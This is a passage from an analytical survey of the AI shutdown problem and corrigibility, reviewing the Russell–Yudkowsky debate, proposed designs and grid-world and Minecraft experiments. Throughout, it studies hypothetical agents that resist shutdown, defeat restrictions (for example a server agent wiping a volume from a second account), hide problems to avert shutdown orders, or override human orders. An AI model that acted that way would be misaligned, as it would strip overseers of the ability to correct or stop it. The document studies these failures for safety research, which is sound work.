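Yudkowsky draws the same distinction for the agent's goal as a whole. He writes V for what humans truly value and T for the utility function the agent will maximize once it has seen all the evidence it can get and averaged over any remaining doubt. If T is very close to V, the designers have solved the whole problem. They could let the agent improve itself as fast as it liked, and it would be careful while learning because it would understand that mistakes were dangerous. If T is far from V, the agent has the same reasons to resist the designers as an agent that had T as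 its fixed objective from the start.

He adds that the agent will resist changes to its prior and to its rule for learning from people. It judges any new rule by where its current rule leads, so it treats a correction as a mistake. He wrote that, as of 2017, nobody had formally proposed a starting point that would lead to V without others immediately finding a flaw in the proposal.

Scott Alexander gives a deliberately absurd example in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley.) An AI is certain that it should fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour, and is unsure only about the colour. Its makers are horrified and try to shut it down. They argue that it should let them, because they would fill the universe with things they like, many of which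 would be the right colour. The AI asks them what their favourite colour is, learns that it is red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips. The AI was uncertain about its goal and learned from people, but only about one detail of that goal.

The AI in this story gives zero probability to what people really want, so its prior is badly wrong. Defenders of assistance games can reasonably reply that this is misspecification, a problem they already knew about. If the prior gives the truth a fair probability and the agent reasons well, the agent is probably right once it is confident that shutdown would be a mistake. But many researchers want an off switch because they expect to get something like the prior wrong. The objection shows that uncertainty within the prior does not protect them from an error in the prior itself.

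### Russell's replies

Alexander sent his account of the dispute to both sides and published responses from Russell and Yudkowsky. Part of their exchange concerns whether anyone can build such an agent. Alexander had written that nobody knows how to give modern AI systems this kind of uncertainty. Russell answered that this is true only of systems based on deep learning, and that future systems may combine deep learning with methods that are easier to program. Yudkowsky accepted that people can train systems to pursue simple goals in fully specified environments such as games, but said they do not know how to direct such a system at real paperclips rather than a webcam image of them.

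Alexander had remarked that learning human preferences only moves the problem up a level, because somebody still has to write the rules for learning them. Russell also objected to this, saying that if you are asked for the square root of a trillion-digit number, it is real progress to write an algorithm for square roots and prove it correct. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences, but complained that this does nothing to solve the shutdown problem, since an agent with a faulty rule will pursue whatever the rule leads it to. The two points are compatible, because Russell was discussing the chance of getting the goal right and Yudkowsky was discussing what happens if the designers get it wrong.

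Russell's main reply on deference is that the agent starts with a weak prior and converges gradually, and that it will choose cautious actions, ask permission and observe more as long as it can get more information. Yudkowsky answers that the agent stops exploring when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which may be long before it is certain. He adds that the agent can foresee that it will stop, and will defend itself in the meantime.

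The server agent shows how early an agent may stop checking. When the probability of harm is 2.3% and another check would lose it more than about 2.3 units, it will wipe the volume while still unsure whether that is harmful. Russell is right that an agent with more to learn will be careful about what it does to the world. But his reply does not show that the agent will let people switch it off, because any reason to go on observing is also a reason to stay switched on.

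Russell's better answer on that point is that Theorem 1 holds for any plan, including "do nothing, keep observing". The agent should therefore propose that plan and leave the humans free to refuse, unless it is already certain what they will decide. They might well refuse if the agent was using scarce resources or blocking the train tracks. Russell asks what the issue would be if its observing was absolutely guaranteed to be harmless.

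This does not help in the table, because staying on scores better than shutting down under both goals. The agent is therefore certain that it should stay on and gains nothing by asking. If it thinks the humans might refuse by mistake, it prefers not to ask.

But suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that staying on would do serious damage, for a score of −20, and that the humans could foresee this. Staying on without asking is worth 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 20 = 6.1, still slightly more than the 6 for shutting down. Asking people who always answer correctly is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 6 = 8.7, so the agent asks.

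The agent will accept its designers' refusal even if it thinks they refuse by mistake in one harmless case out of ten. A refusal raises the agent's estimate of the probability of damage from 10% to 53%, and shutting down is the better choice whenever that probability is above about 10%. If the agent had started with a probability of one in a thousand, the same refusal would raise it to only 1%, and the agent would stay on against its designers' wishes.

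Russell's answer therefore works for an agent that takes seriously the possibility that its continued operation is harmful in ways humans can recognize. An agent will resist shutdown if its prior neglects this possibility, or if misleading evidence has led it to dismiss the possibility.

Russell thinks Yudkowsky's side has misunderstood the proposal. He says an agent could become certain of a very bad utility function only if its designers gave it a prior that ruled out everything else. He also considers a prior that excludes the true utility function but includes one that differs from it by 0.1%. If people then got at least 99.9% of the possible utility, they would probably do much better than they could by themselves.

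This is true if people do get 99.9% of the utility, but a small error in the agent's utility function can cause a large loss. Suppose people care equally about 1,000 things and the function leaves one out. If the values of these things add up, people lose about a thousandth of the total. But if the agent leaves out something the rest depend on, such as breathable air, it may use that up and destroy nearly everything. Alexander says the paperclip argument applies even to differences of 1% or 0.1%.

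Yudkowsky expects the error to be large in any case. He believes that any learning rule people now know how to state would leave the agent with an average utility function so far from human values that maximizing it would destroy everything humans care about. Neither he nor Russell supports his estimate with more than examples, and their exchange ends on this point.

### Is resisting shutdown always bad?

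Rohin Shah, who worked with Mindermann on active inverse reward design, questions whether people should want an agent that always accepts shutdown. If a toddler in a rage wishes its parents were dead, parents who care about the toddler should not grant the wish. Similarly, an agent that understands what people want may be right to refuse some orders.

Recent work on shutdown makes some allowance for this objection. The philosopher Elliott Thornley's version of the shutdown problem requires an agent to shut down when somebody presses its shutdown button, and not to try to prevent or cause the press. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* asks only that the agent not try to prevent shutdown requests in specified circumstances, because different behaviour may be desirable in different cases. It also drops the ban on causing such requests, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might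 do well to encourage its own shutdown. These changes are sensible, but somebody has to judge whether the specified circumstances apply. If the agent judges this from its own beliefs about what people want, a faulty prior can lead it to resist shutdown when people most need to stop it.

Shah also sees nothing wrong with an agent that eventually maximizes a fixed reward function, as long as it has found the right one. People fear fixed reward functions because they expect to choose the wrong one, whereas an assistance-game agent would spend a very long time making sure it had the right one. Suppose a superintelligent agent has a billion years to do good. If it spends 1,000 years learning one more fact about what people want, it loses about a millionth of that time. The delay is worthwhile if there is more than one chance in a million that the fact will double the value of everything the agent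 does.

This is a good answer to the worry that the agent will act on a hasty guess. It suggests that an agent with a long future and a sound prior would hold back from irreversible actions for centuries. But it does not make the agent any more willing to accept shutdown, because the more the agent expects to learn, the more it loses by being shut down. The answer also depends on the length of the agent's task. An agent that has to free disk space by tonight will stop learning much sooner.

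Shah's argument applies to a well-specified agent, which has exactly the right range of possible reward functions and model of how human behaviour depends on them. He grants that nobody knows how to specify these, and that the safety margins may be very narrow. Still, he doubts that a slight error would easily produce an agent that sees nothing wrong with killing people, since there is so much evidence that people do not want to be killed. That seems right for values that people express constantly. There is much less evidence about what people want for choices that nobody has faced, and a very capable agent could make many of those choices.

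Lawrence Chan, commenting on the exchange while he was a doctoral student at CHAI with Russell as one of his advisers, said his own position was a lot closer to Yudkowsky's. He agrees with Russell that people want an agent to accept shutdown because they suspect it will not do what they want. He therefore regards the off-switch argument as a good description of why people want deference, but not as an algorithm that anyone should implement.

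Chan expects that with almost any prior and updating rule people know how to write, the agent will quickly stop accepting correction, because obeying a shutdown order will no longer be its best way to learn. The approach fails when the designers get the prior or the updating rule wrong, which is when they most need the agent to accept correction. He would prefer a method that still works when designers make fairly large mistakes. He also reports that in an informal survey by another CHAI student, two-thirds of respondents sided more with Yudkowsky than with Russell. The survey is weak evidence about who is right, but it shows that the objection had persuaded many people who knew the Berkeley programme well.

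### What the two sides disagree about

Alexander thinks Russell's replies are sound unless the agent could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct, in which case he thinks Yudkowsky's are. This is mostly right. Russell says that an AI with a fixed, known utility function will not want anyone to switch it off. He and Yudkowsky therefore agree that an agent certain of the wrong goal will resist being switched off, but they disagree about how likely designers are to build one. Shah and Chan disagree on the same question, since Shah is more hopeful that a slightly wrong model would still lead to acceptable results.

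Russell and Yudkowsky also want different things from an off switch. For Russell, a press of the switch is one more piece of evidence about human preferences, and the agent should give it due weight. Yudkowsky wants the switch to work even if the agent weighs evidence wrongly. In Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, he describes an agent that accepts that its whole formula for learning from its programmers may be wrong, in some sense that goes beyond one more uncertainty to average over. Such an agent would let its programmers observe and correct it, rather than learn what it could from them and then ignore them.

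He admits that he does not know how to build this agent. An ordinary agent that sees people moving towards the off switch updates on that and then trusts the result. The designers would need this one to keep doubting the result even after it had taken their objections into account. A designer who suspects that the agent's prior is wrong has good reason to ask for this, even though one might object that a rational agent ought to trust its conclusions once it has considered all the evidence.

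The objection is weaker for less capable agents, which have little to gain by learning alone. If the server agent can't learn much from inspecting the volume, and the administrator answers messages within a minute, its best option is to ask her. The agent has less reason to ask as it gets better at working out what she would say.

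## Proposals to make deference last

There are two broad ways to answer the objection that an agent stops deferring once it has learned enough. One is to keep the agent uncertain. The other is to give it a reason to defer that doesn't depend on uncertainty.

The off-switch result requires that the agent have no other source of the same information, a condition Clark restates. Proposals of the first kind can fail this condition even if the agent's uncertainty lasts, because the agent may still do better by defeating the restriction and learning some other way.

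### Preferences that keep changing

If people's preferences keep changing, the agent will always have more to learn. If a plan's value is fixed, the robot whose clues each have an error of standard deviation 2 becomes less and less uncertain about it, with its uncertainty shrinking towards zero as the clues accumulate. If the value instead shifts between clues by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, the robot's uncertainty levels off at a standard deviation of about 1.25. For a plan with a mean value of 1, its incentive to wait, Δ, then stays at about 0.15 however long it watches. If the shifts have a standard deviation of only 0.1, Δ settles at about 0.002, which is too small to matter.

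Even with large shifts in people's goals, the agent can disable its switch and keep following clues about what they want. In the earlier example with goals A and B, the agent scored 9 by staying on and learning the goal, and 6 by shutting down. Suppose the humans change their goal during the task, and the agent loses 1 more unit each time it has to learn the new one. Staying on is then worth 8 if it expects one change and 7 if it expects two. The agent therefore has a lasting reason to watch people, but no reason to obey a shutdown order unless it expects more than three changes, and by then the humans would do better without it anyway.

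It also has a reason to stop them from changing their minds, since it saves 1 unit for each change it prevents. Neth's worry that a robot might make a human's preferences easier to satisfy is therefore more serious here.

Changing preferences make matters worse for fixed rules, because a rule becomes weaker evidence as it ages. Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance that the administrator's wishes about the storage volume are replaced by new ones, which have a 5% chance of favouring keeping it. When a block on wiping the volume is new, the probability that wiping it would do harm is 32%. After about eight and a half years, that probability falls below the break-even point of 9%, and the agent wipes the volume.

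### An agent that doubts its own model

Another approach is to make the agent unsure of its model of the designers. The server agent inspected the volume, judged its findings 20 times as likely if wiping was harmless as if it was harmful, and concluded that it should defeat the block. Suppose it now allows a 20% chance that this judgement is mistaken and that important volumes look exactly like abandoned ones. The findings are then only about four times as likely if wiping is harmless. They lower the probability of harm to 10% instead of 2.3%, so the agent obeys the block, as it would with any doubt above about 17%.

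But the agent can investigate this doubt too. If it looks up what important volumes have looked like in the past, and its doubt falls to 5%, defeating the block is worth about 5 units. Some doubts will remain after any investigation. Armstrong and Mindermann showed, for example, that observation alone cannot settle whether people are competent or systematically perverse. The agent averages over these doubts. With a permanent 20% doubt, it would leave the block on this volume in place, but it would defeat the block if a mistake would lose 50 units instead of 100.

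Yudkowsky wants an agent that would distrust even its formula for learning from people, which requires a more radical kind of doubt. When people try to shut the agent down, it would take this as a sign that its reasoning about its goal is flawed at every level, so that it will reach the wrong answer even after accounting for people's belief that it is wrong. The only conclusion it could trust would be that it should shut down.

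This is stranger than expecting to be wrong. An agent that chose between goals A and B, and expected to be wrong nine times out of ten, could reverse each choice and expect to be right nine times out of ten. Yudkowsky's agent would have to believe that the reversed choice would also be wrong.

He compares this to Death in Damascus, a problem from decision theory. You must either stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who is an excellent predictor, has told you that he will be waiting in whichever city you choose. If you settle on Aleppo, you have reason to think that Death is there, so Damascus looks safer, and the reverse happens if you settle on Damascus. The agent faces a similar problem in choosing between A and B, but it can also shut down. It does so if it expects to score about 1 by pursuing whichever goal it settles on and 6 by shutting down.

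An agent that believed this would pass the test, because it would expect anything it learned by itself to mislead it. However, nobody has shown how to build such an agent. Some nonstandard decision theories can represent Death in Damascus, but they differ on how to reason in it, and Yudkowsky says it is unclear whether any of them can be adapted to corrigibility. It is also hard to see how the belief would survive evidence. If the agent found records of people shutting down systems that had been right, it would have grounds to trust itself a little more. Its designers would have to stop it from drawing that conclusion without making it useless at its job.

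### Obedience before the task

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli and colleagues build obedience to a shutdown command into the agent's utility. Like Thornley, they require that the agent neither prevent shutdown nor cause it against the human's wishes. They also require that the human's preferences about shutdown and about the task be independent of each other, since the command is an emergency stop.

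Because of that independence, the agent's utility has to be a sum of two numbers, one for shutting down or staying on and one for the task. If the first number doesn't depend on her command, the agent will sometimes block a shutdown she wants or cause one she doesn't. So that number has to be a bonus for doing what she said.

Suppose the server agent gets 15 units for obeying a shutdown command and 10 for each job it finishes. With one job left, it obeys. With two jobs left, it can get 20 units by blocking the shutdown, so it does. Any finite bonus fails this way if there are enough jobs. An infinite bonus fails because infinity plus 3 is the same as infinity plus 7, so the agent's total is the same whether it does a job well or badly.

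Benavoli and colleagues solve this with a lexicographic utility, under which the agent compares its options by obedience first and by task performance only if they tie. Obeying with no jobs finished beats disobeying with a million finished, and among obedient options the agent picks the one that is best for the task. The utility is called "non-Archimedean" because no number of finished jobs can outweigh one act of obedience.

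The guarantee holds if the agent recognizes the command correctly and has this ranking built in. Benavoli and colleagues advise against learning the ranking from people's choices. If the data didn't record what the human had ordered, for example, the agent would learn to favour whichever option people had chosen more often, shutting down or staying on. They leave open how to implement the ranking in a real system.

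They also leave out how the agent behaves over time. In their model, the agent acts after the human has given her command. An agent that can act beforehand will obey if she orders a shutdown and leave its jobs unfinished, but if she never gives the order, it will be just as obedient and will finish them. It therefore has a reason to keep her from giving the order, perhaps by hiding a problem that would alarm her. The ranking doesn't prevent this, because the two outcomes tie on obedience.

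The same method is harder to apply to vaguer rules. If "do not kill" outranks every task, a robot may refuse to drive out for coffee, because driving always carries some chance of killing someone. If "never delete anything the designers want" outranks every task, the server agent may never delete anything. Benavoli and colleagues think a shutdown command is a better candidate because it is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences, as airlines do by having a pilot on board in case the autopilot switches off.

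In this design, uncertainty still makes the agent defer, but only on questions about the task. It does so for the same reason as in the off-switch game, and it likewise has less reason to defer if the human seems unreliable. Benavoli and colleagues point out that designers may make the human seem unreliable by the way they question her. Suppose an administrator cares about both speed and privacy and has no settled way to trade one for the other. If she must always pick one of two options, she may pick differently on different days, and the agent will treat this as error. An agent that was sure of her preferences would then never defer to her. Letting her answer that she can't compare the options removes this problem, which is why the paper's title calls for incomplete preferences.

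### Five ranked objectives

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five objectives. In descending order of weight, they are waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of its scores on them, and the weights must be far enough apart that a lower objective cannot outweigh a higher one.

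Suppose the weights are 600, 400, 300, 250 and 1, and the task is worth between −100 and 100. The agent scores +1 on the first objective if it waits and −1 if it acts without approval, so it gains 2 × 600 = 1,200 by waiting. It could lose at most 1,050 on the other objectives (2 × 300 for truthfulness, 250 for irreversible effects and 200 for the task). It therefore waits, however sure it is that the task is a good idea.

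Nayebi proves that, in a single round, an agent with such weights always waits if waiting is possible and the task's value has a known limit. This holds no matter how irrational or badly informed the human is. In Garber and colleagues' file-deletion example, this agent would wait even when it knew the code was legacy.

A corrigible agent may still do harm. Nayebi shows that corrigibility neither guarantees nor requires that an agent be beneficial on average. Guaranteeing a benefit requires that the human stop the agent whenever she expects its plan to be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown itself not be harmful on average. Her judgement therefore still has to be good, even though the agent no longer has to trust it.

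Designers would have to train a real agent to recognize waiting, truthfulness and the other behaviors it is scored on, and it would make mistakes. Nayebi shows that the probability of a violation rises at most in proportion to the error. With the weights above, the probability is at most the total error divided by 30. The total error is the loss from imperfect planning plus four times the error in the agent's scores. If the planning loss is 1 unit and the score error is 0.5, the total is 3 and the limit is 10%. But the score error is the largest error in any possible situation, not the average. If the agent scored waiting at −1 instead of +1 in one rare case, the score error would be 1,200 units and the limit would be above 100%, so it would rule nothing out. Nayebi describes what remains as an ordinary machine-learning problem of data and generalization. That is optimistic, because Carey's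 objection was about this kind of rare and severe mistake.

Nayebi also extends the theorem to agents that act over many rounds and create other agents, but the extension applies only to agents that value future rewards very little. Let γ be the value of a reward in the next round as a fraction of its value now, and let M be the largest total score in one round. The extension assumes that three safety margins all exceed 2Mγ / (1 − γ). One of those margins is always smaller than the fourth weight, and M is always more than four times that weight, so the assumption can hold only if γ is below 1/9. Larger weights don't help, because they also raise M. The single-round theorem is the more useful result, because agents that carry out long tasks have to value the future much more than this.

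### Learning when to ask

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left repeated decisions to future work. Overman and Bayati (2025) study them in *The Oversight Game*, without trying to work out what the human wants. They leave a trained agent unchanged and add a layer that decides at each step whether to "play" (act alone) or "ask". At the same time, the human decides whether to "trust" or "oversee". She can change or stop the action only if the agent asks and she oversees.

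The main theorem is that if the agent gains by playing instead of asking in some situation, the human doesn't lose by it, provided two conditions hold. The first is that the game has a potential, a single quantity that rises or falls by exactly as much as either player gains or loses by changing their own behaviour. The second is that the human gets no separate benefit from being asked. The proof splits the human's payoff into the potential and a part that depends only on what the agent does. If the agent gains by playing instead of asking, the potential rises, and by the second condition the other part doesn't fall.

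The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the two players the same reward, which makes the theorem obvious. In the experiments, both players lose much more for an unsafe action than for a question or an act of oversight. In one experiment, they lose 50 units for an unsafe action and 0.1 for each question and each act of oversight. Ignoring any detour, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of an unsafe action is above 0.2/50, or 0.4%.

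In that experiment, Overman and Bayati trained the original agent on a grid of dirt and grass, then added three patches of lava. The human recognizes lava but doesn't know the way to the goal, so her corrections are random safe moves. The two players learned to ask and oversee near the lava, and unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero. However, they learned this by running into lava, and a server agent that learned the same way would have to destroy some important volumes first.

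In a second experiment, Overman and Bayati used 144 scenarios in which an assistant handles tools such as email or a smart lock, often with unclear instructions. On scenarios held out from training, the assistant asked the human at 99.4% of the risky steps and only 3.9% of the safe ones. Another language model played the human, though, and the researchers had labelled the risky steps in advance for use in the rewards.

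The method doesn't need the agent to stay uncertain, since the agent asks to avoid losing reward for unsafe actions. But somebody has to list the unsafe actions. If the list omits something people care about, the players' shared reward no longer matches what the human wants, and the theorem doesn't guarantee her protection. Overman and Bayati prove a weaker result for players whose rewards differ slightly. If each reward departs from a common one by at most κ per step, the human can lose at most 4κ / (1 − γ) when the agent gains by playing. With κ at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, that limit is 40 units, nearly as much as the loss from one unsafe action.

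### No preference about shutdown

Thornley proposes building an agent that doesn't care when it is shut down, so that it has no need to defer. The agent has preferences only between courses of events of equal length. If it will be shut down at noon, it would rather finish five jobs by then than three. But it has no preference between finishing five jobs by noon and finishing fifty by midnight, and it doesn't regard them as equally good either. Its preferences are therefore incomplete, as the human's are in the design of Benavoli and colleagues. The hope is that such an agent will have no reason to delay its shutdown, whatever it believes about its designers, because a delay only exchanges one length for another. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others have trained agents in small grid worlds to choose at random between the available lengths and do as well as possible within each.

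David Thorstad argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that some technical solutions carry a high "safety tax", meaning that they make agents safer but reduce their performance. His one detailed example is these agents, which are trained to be neutral about how long a game lasts. In his grid world, a game lasts two steps, but the agent can press a button to add three more, giving it time to collect more coins. An ordinary agent presses the button, while a neutral agent presses it only half the time. If the short game offered 1 coin and the long one 101, the neutral agent would collect 51 on average and the ordinary agent 101. Yet both would get the maximum score on the measure of usefulness that Cullen and colleagues use, because it compares an agent only with the best possible result for the same length. The loss has no upper limit, since the long game could offer any number of coins.

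Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a man who doesn't pay his taxes because he reasons that he will be better off not paying whether or not he is jailed. The man ignores his influence on whether he goes to jail, just as the agent ignores its influence on how long it runs.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness, and they think the expected number of coins is a better guide to that. Thorstad therefore reads them as giving up some competence to get the shutdown behaviour they want. One can also reply that the button stands for an agent prolonging its own operation, which designers are trying to prevent, so they should expect to lose whatever the agent would have gained by it. The objection is stronger when an agent has a legitimate reason to run for longer, such as recharging its battery to finish a delivery.

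The other designs reduce performance too, though Thorstad doesn't examine them. Clark cites work by Milli and others showing that when people make mistakes, an agent that acts on their underlying preferences can do better than one that follows their orders. An agent that always waits for approval loses that advantage. In the Oversight Game, if each correction reduces reward on the original task by at most ε, the total loss is at most ε / (1 − γ). With ε at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, that limit is 10 units, as much as the agent in the grid world gets for reaching its goal.

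Whether such losses are worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without these measures. Thorstad thinks the case for expecting catastrophic resistance is incomplete, partly because a shutdown request is itself evidence. His dog, for example, likes to eat disgusting things but drops them when told to. An agent might similarly prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop, then take the request as a sign that continuing could be disastrous. This is the same as the Berkeley argument and has the same limit.

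### Evidence or priority

| Proposal | How the agent treats a restriction | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Changing preferences | As evidence, which goes out of date | The agent can't keep up with the changes by itself |
| Doubt about its model of the designers | As evidence | The doubt lasts, and a mistake would be serious |
| Yudkowsky's belief in its own error | As evidence that its reasoning has failed | Somebody finds a way to build it |
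| Benavoli and colleagues | Shutdown commands as a fixed priority, other answers as evidence | The human has already given the command |
| Nayebi | As a fixed priority | One round, with a limit on the task's value |
| Oversight Game | As neither, since it asks when asking raises its reward | The shared reward covers what the human cares about |
| Thornley | As neither, since it has no preference about when it stops | Training produces these preferences reliably |

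A fixed priority lasts even after the agent has learned all it can, but it covers only what the designers thought to include. If they rank "don't edit the permissions file" above every task, the server agent may still wipe the volume from the second account. Treating the block as evidence would cover both routes, but only while the agent finds the evidence convincing. The two-layer design of Benavoli and colleagues could in principle combine these strengths by putting a few clear commands in the first layer and leaving everything else to inference in the second.

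## Simulated agents that infer their goal

Researchers have built agents that infer a goal from what people do, first in small grid worlds and later in Minecraft and in conversation. The experiments test whether the inference works when an agent has to approximate it, and what happens when the agent's assumptions are wrong. They provide less evidence about restrictions, because few of the agents had a restriction to defeat.

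### Lavaland

In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned the story of Alice's robot into a grid world called Lavaland. Each square is target, dirt, grass or lava. Alice writes her proxy reward for a training map that is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The researchers then tested two robots on maps where 5% of the squares were lava. One was a literal optimizer, which maximizes the proxy as written, and the other used inverse reward design. For each robot, they measured the share of runs in which it entered lava.

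In the simplest version, the robot has a separate indicator for each type of terrain, including lava. The proxy gives the lava indicator an arbitrary weight, which made no difference on the training map. The literal optimizer uses this weight as given and may drive straight across the lava. The other robot treats the weight as unreliable and goes around.

In another version, the robot has two sensors that always agree in training. On the test map, lava looks like grass to the first sensor and like the target to the second. A literal optimizer that relies on the second sensor may head for the lava if the lava is closer than the real target. Because Alice's reward function would have worked equally well in training with either sensor, the inferring robot goes to a square that both identify as the target.

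In the hardest version, the robot receives 50 numbers for each square instead of indicators. The numbers are drawn from a distribution that depends on the terrain, and Alice has forgotten that lava might exist. She can either fit a formula that predicts reward directly from the 50 numbers, using 1,000 samples of familiar terrain, or train a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target and attach rewards to the labels.

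The inferring robot avoided lava much better than the literal optimizer with indicators, with conflicting sensors, and with rewards fitted to the raw numbers. Both robots did worse with the classifier, which has to give every lava square a familiar label. If a map has ten lava squares and the classifier mislabels each as a target one time in ten, there is a 65% chance of at least one false target. The inference is also harder, because the robot plans its training behaviour on terrain the classifier has already labelled. It then has to find rewards that explain this behaviour and estimate how uncertain they are.

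The server agent would have a similar problem if its software labelled every volume "active" or "abandoned". A volume under a legal hold would get one of those labels, so the agent would lose its reason for doubt before it started to infer what the designers want.

### The worst-case planner

The Lavaland robot was cautious because its planner scored routes by the worst of a sample of plausible rewards instead of the average. Inference alone did not make it cautious.

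Suppose the robot's prior makes every value of a lava square between −1 and +1 equally likely. The robot learns nothing about lava in training, so its posterior is the same. The average value is 0, which would not deter it from crossing lava. If it instead draws ten values from the posterior and uses the lowest, it will value lava at about −0.82 on average, or about −0.98 with 100 draws. It will then go around the lava.

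The robot's caution also depends on how its planner combines the reward functions it has sampled. Suppose a route crosses two squares of different unfamiliar terrain, and the robot has sampled two reward functions. One scores the squares −1 and +1, and the other +1 and −1. Both functions give the route a total of 0, so it looks harmless if the robot judges it by the worst total. If the robot instead takes the worst score for each square, the total is −2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared these methods before the main experiment and found the square-by-square one much more robust. They suspect this is because a limited sample often contains no single function that penalizes every unfamiliar terrain at once.

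A worst-case planner also needs a zero point for rewards. Suppose crossing the lava is worth somewhere between 1 unit less and 1 unit more than going round. If the planner sets going round at 0, the worst case for crossing is −1, so the robot goes round. If it sets crossing at 0, the worst case for going round is −1, so the robot crosses. In the preliminary comparison, it worked best to measure rewards relative to what the robot would typically have encountered in training. The researchers think this worked because the test maps resembled the training map, and they expect the best zero point to vary between situations. They also chose the planner using the versions with indicators and with conflicting sensors, so their results may overstate how well it works elsewhere.

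Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the planner also avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold. A server agent with this planner might leave an unfamiliar volume alone, but it might also avoid using a new backup tool its designers had installed. The researchers expected that the robot could make better use of its uncertainty by asking the designer follow-up questions.

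### Asking the designer

In 2018, Mindermann and colleagues built an agent that infers its goal. In their flight-booking example, Alice's reward function left her opinion of overnight flights unknown. The agent offers her two reward functions that both ignore stops. One would lead to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither, but she prefers the daytime flight, so the agent learns that she would pay extra to avoid flying overnight.

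Comparisons between bad options are useful because a designer who picks from a complete list reveals only her favourite. A list of ten reward functions allows only ten answers, but a series of comparisons between pairs could reveal her whole ranking, which has more than 3.6 million possibilities. The agent chooses the question from which it expects to learn the most about the true reward. It can ask the designer to pick from a short list, or to adjust the weights of a few features while the rest stay fixed.

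Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on a choice among 100 flights and on a grid world where a robot should approach some objects and avoid others. The agent could ask 20 questions about one training environment, and the researchers then measured how much reward it lost in 100 new ones. Even randomly chosen short questions worked better than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers. Carefully chosen questions worked better still, and the agent often recovered the true reward completely.

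In some tests, the true reward depended on combinations of features. An agent that wrongly assumed the reward was a simple weighted sum became very sure of its conclusion, but still lost a lot of reward in new environments. This bears directly on the fully updated deference objection, because if the agent had deferred only while it was unsure, it would have stopped deferring while it was still wrong.

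The method succeeded under favourable conditions, with a simulated designer that answered the questions using the same formula and rationality parameter that the agent assumed. The method also cannot learn the value of something absent from the training environment, such as lava. The agent would not have been especially cautious about lava either, because it planned with its average estimate of the reward.

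### Obedience that fades

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that keeps learning from a human who makes mistakes. In each round, the human orders the robot to take one of ten actions, and the robot then takes the action it estimates is best for her. An action's value is a weighted sum of ten features, and the robot has to learn the weights from her orders. The paper measures the robot's obedience, which is the probability that it follows an order, and how much more reward it gets than a robot that always obeys.

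As the robot learned, it got more reward and obeyed less, until it followed only the optimal orders. If a human gives the best order 80% of the time, the robot ends up obeying 80% of her orders and overriding the rest. When she makes more mistakes, the robot learns more slowly but eventually gains more by overriding her. If she never makes mistakes, the ideal robot always obeys.

This is the closest test of what happens when an agent is no longer uncertain, and the result matches the objection. By the end, the robot did what it would have done without the order. The human benefited because the robot's model of her was correct.

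Milli and colleagues then gave the robot faulty models of her preferences. When the model left out some features she cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. When the model included extra features that did not matter to her, the robot obeyed more than it did with the correct model and still reached the maximum reward. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few. For the server agent, this would mean considering logs, privacy and legal holds even if its designers turned out to care only about speed and backups.

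If an agent's model of what its designers want is missing a feature, the agent can reject even the first order it receives. Suppose the server agent assumes its designers care only about speed and free space, and that wiping twice as much of a volume has twice the effect on both. The administrator orders it to wipe half the volume. Whatever weights the agent considers, either wiping all of it or wiping none scores at least as well as wiping half. The agent may therefore treat the order as a mistake, although the other half might contain logs she needs.

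The theoretically best robot combines a person's orders with its prior about her preferences. A simpler robot ignores the prior and uses the preference weights that make her past orders most likely. It is at least as likely to follow her first order as any other robot in the study that infers her preferences. Unlike the theoretically best robot, it is also unaffected by a wrong estimate of how often she makes small and large mistakes, provided her mistakes have the assumed exponential form. A wrong estimate multiplies all the estimated weights by the same number, which does not change the best action.

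The trial period of obedience that Carey criticized uses this simpler robot. In the simulations, the trial period lasted ten orders, and the robot checked separately whether it could make sense of each one. A robot with this check did better than one without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were missing.

### An assistant in Minecraft

*AssistanceZero* describes an assistance game with more than 10^400 possible goals, whereas most earlier ones had at most about ten. A person builds a house in a small version of Minecraft, and an assistant tries to help without seeing the plan. They share a reward of +1 for correctly placing or removing a block and −1 for doing so incorrectly.

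A standard reinforcement-learning method failed at this. Early in training, the assistant usually put blocks in the wrong position because it was not given the plan, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting the plan from choosing actions. One part of its neural network predicts which type of block belongs in each position, and another predicts what the person will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves. It averages the reward over possible plans, so it lacks the Lavaland planner's built-in caution.

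In tests with simulated people, the AssistanceZero assistant built about 26% of each house and left the person with 179 blocks to place or remove instead of 245. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built about 3% and saved the person only about four actions. Real players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitator 1.7, and a human expert 4.0.

The assistant also generalized from corrections. In one case, it had built the walls too tall. When the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the rest. The server agent needs to make this kind of inference when a restriction on one account is a reason not to wipe the volume from another.

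The study's tests of models of human behaviour were less encouraging for inverse reward design. One model approximated the kind of person described by the rationality parameter β. It predicted the players' actions much worse than models that imitated recorded play. It also built faster than people did, finishing 99% of a house in ten minutes compared with their 80%. A model combining imitation with planning finished 75% and predicted people's actions fairly well. A different value of β might have worked better, but the result is a reason to check the assumption behind β against real behaviour before relying on it.

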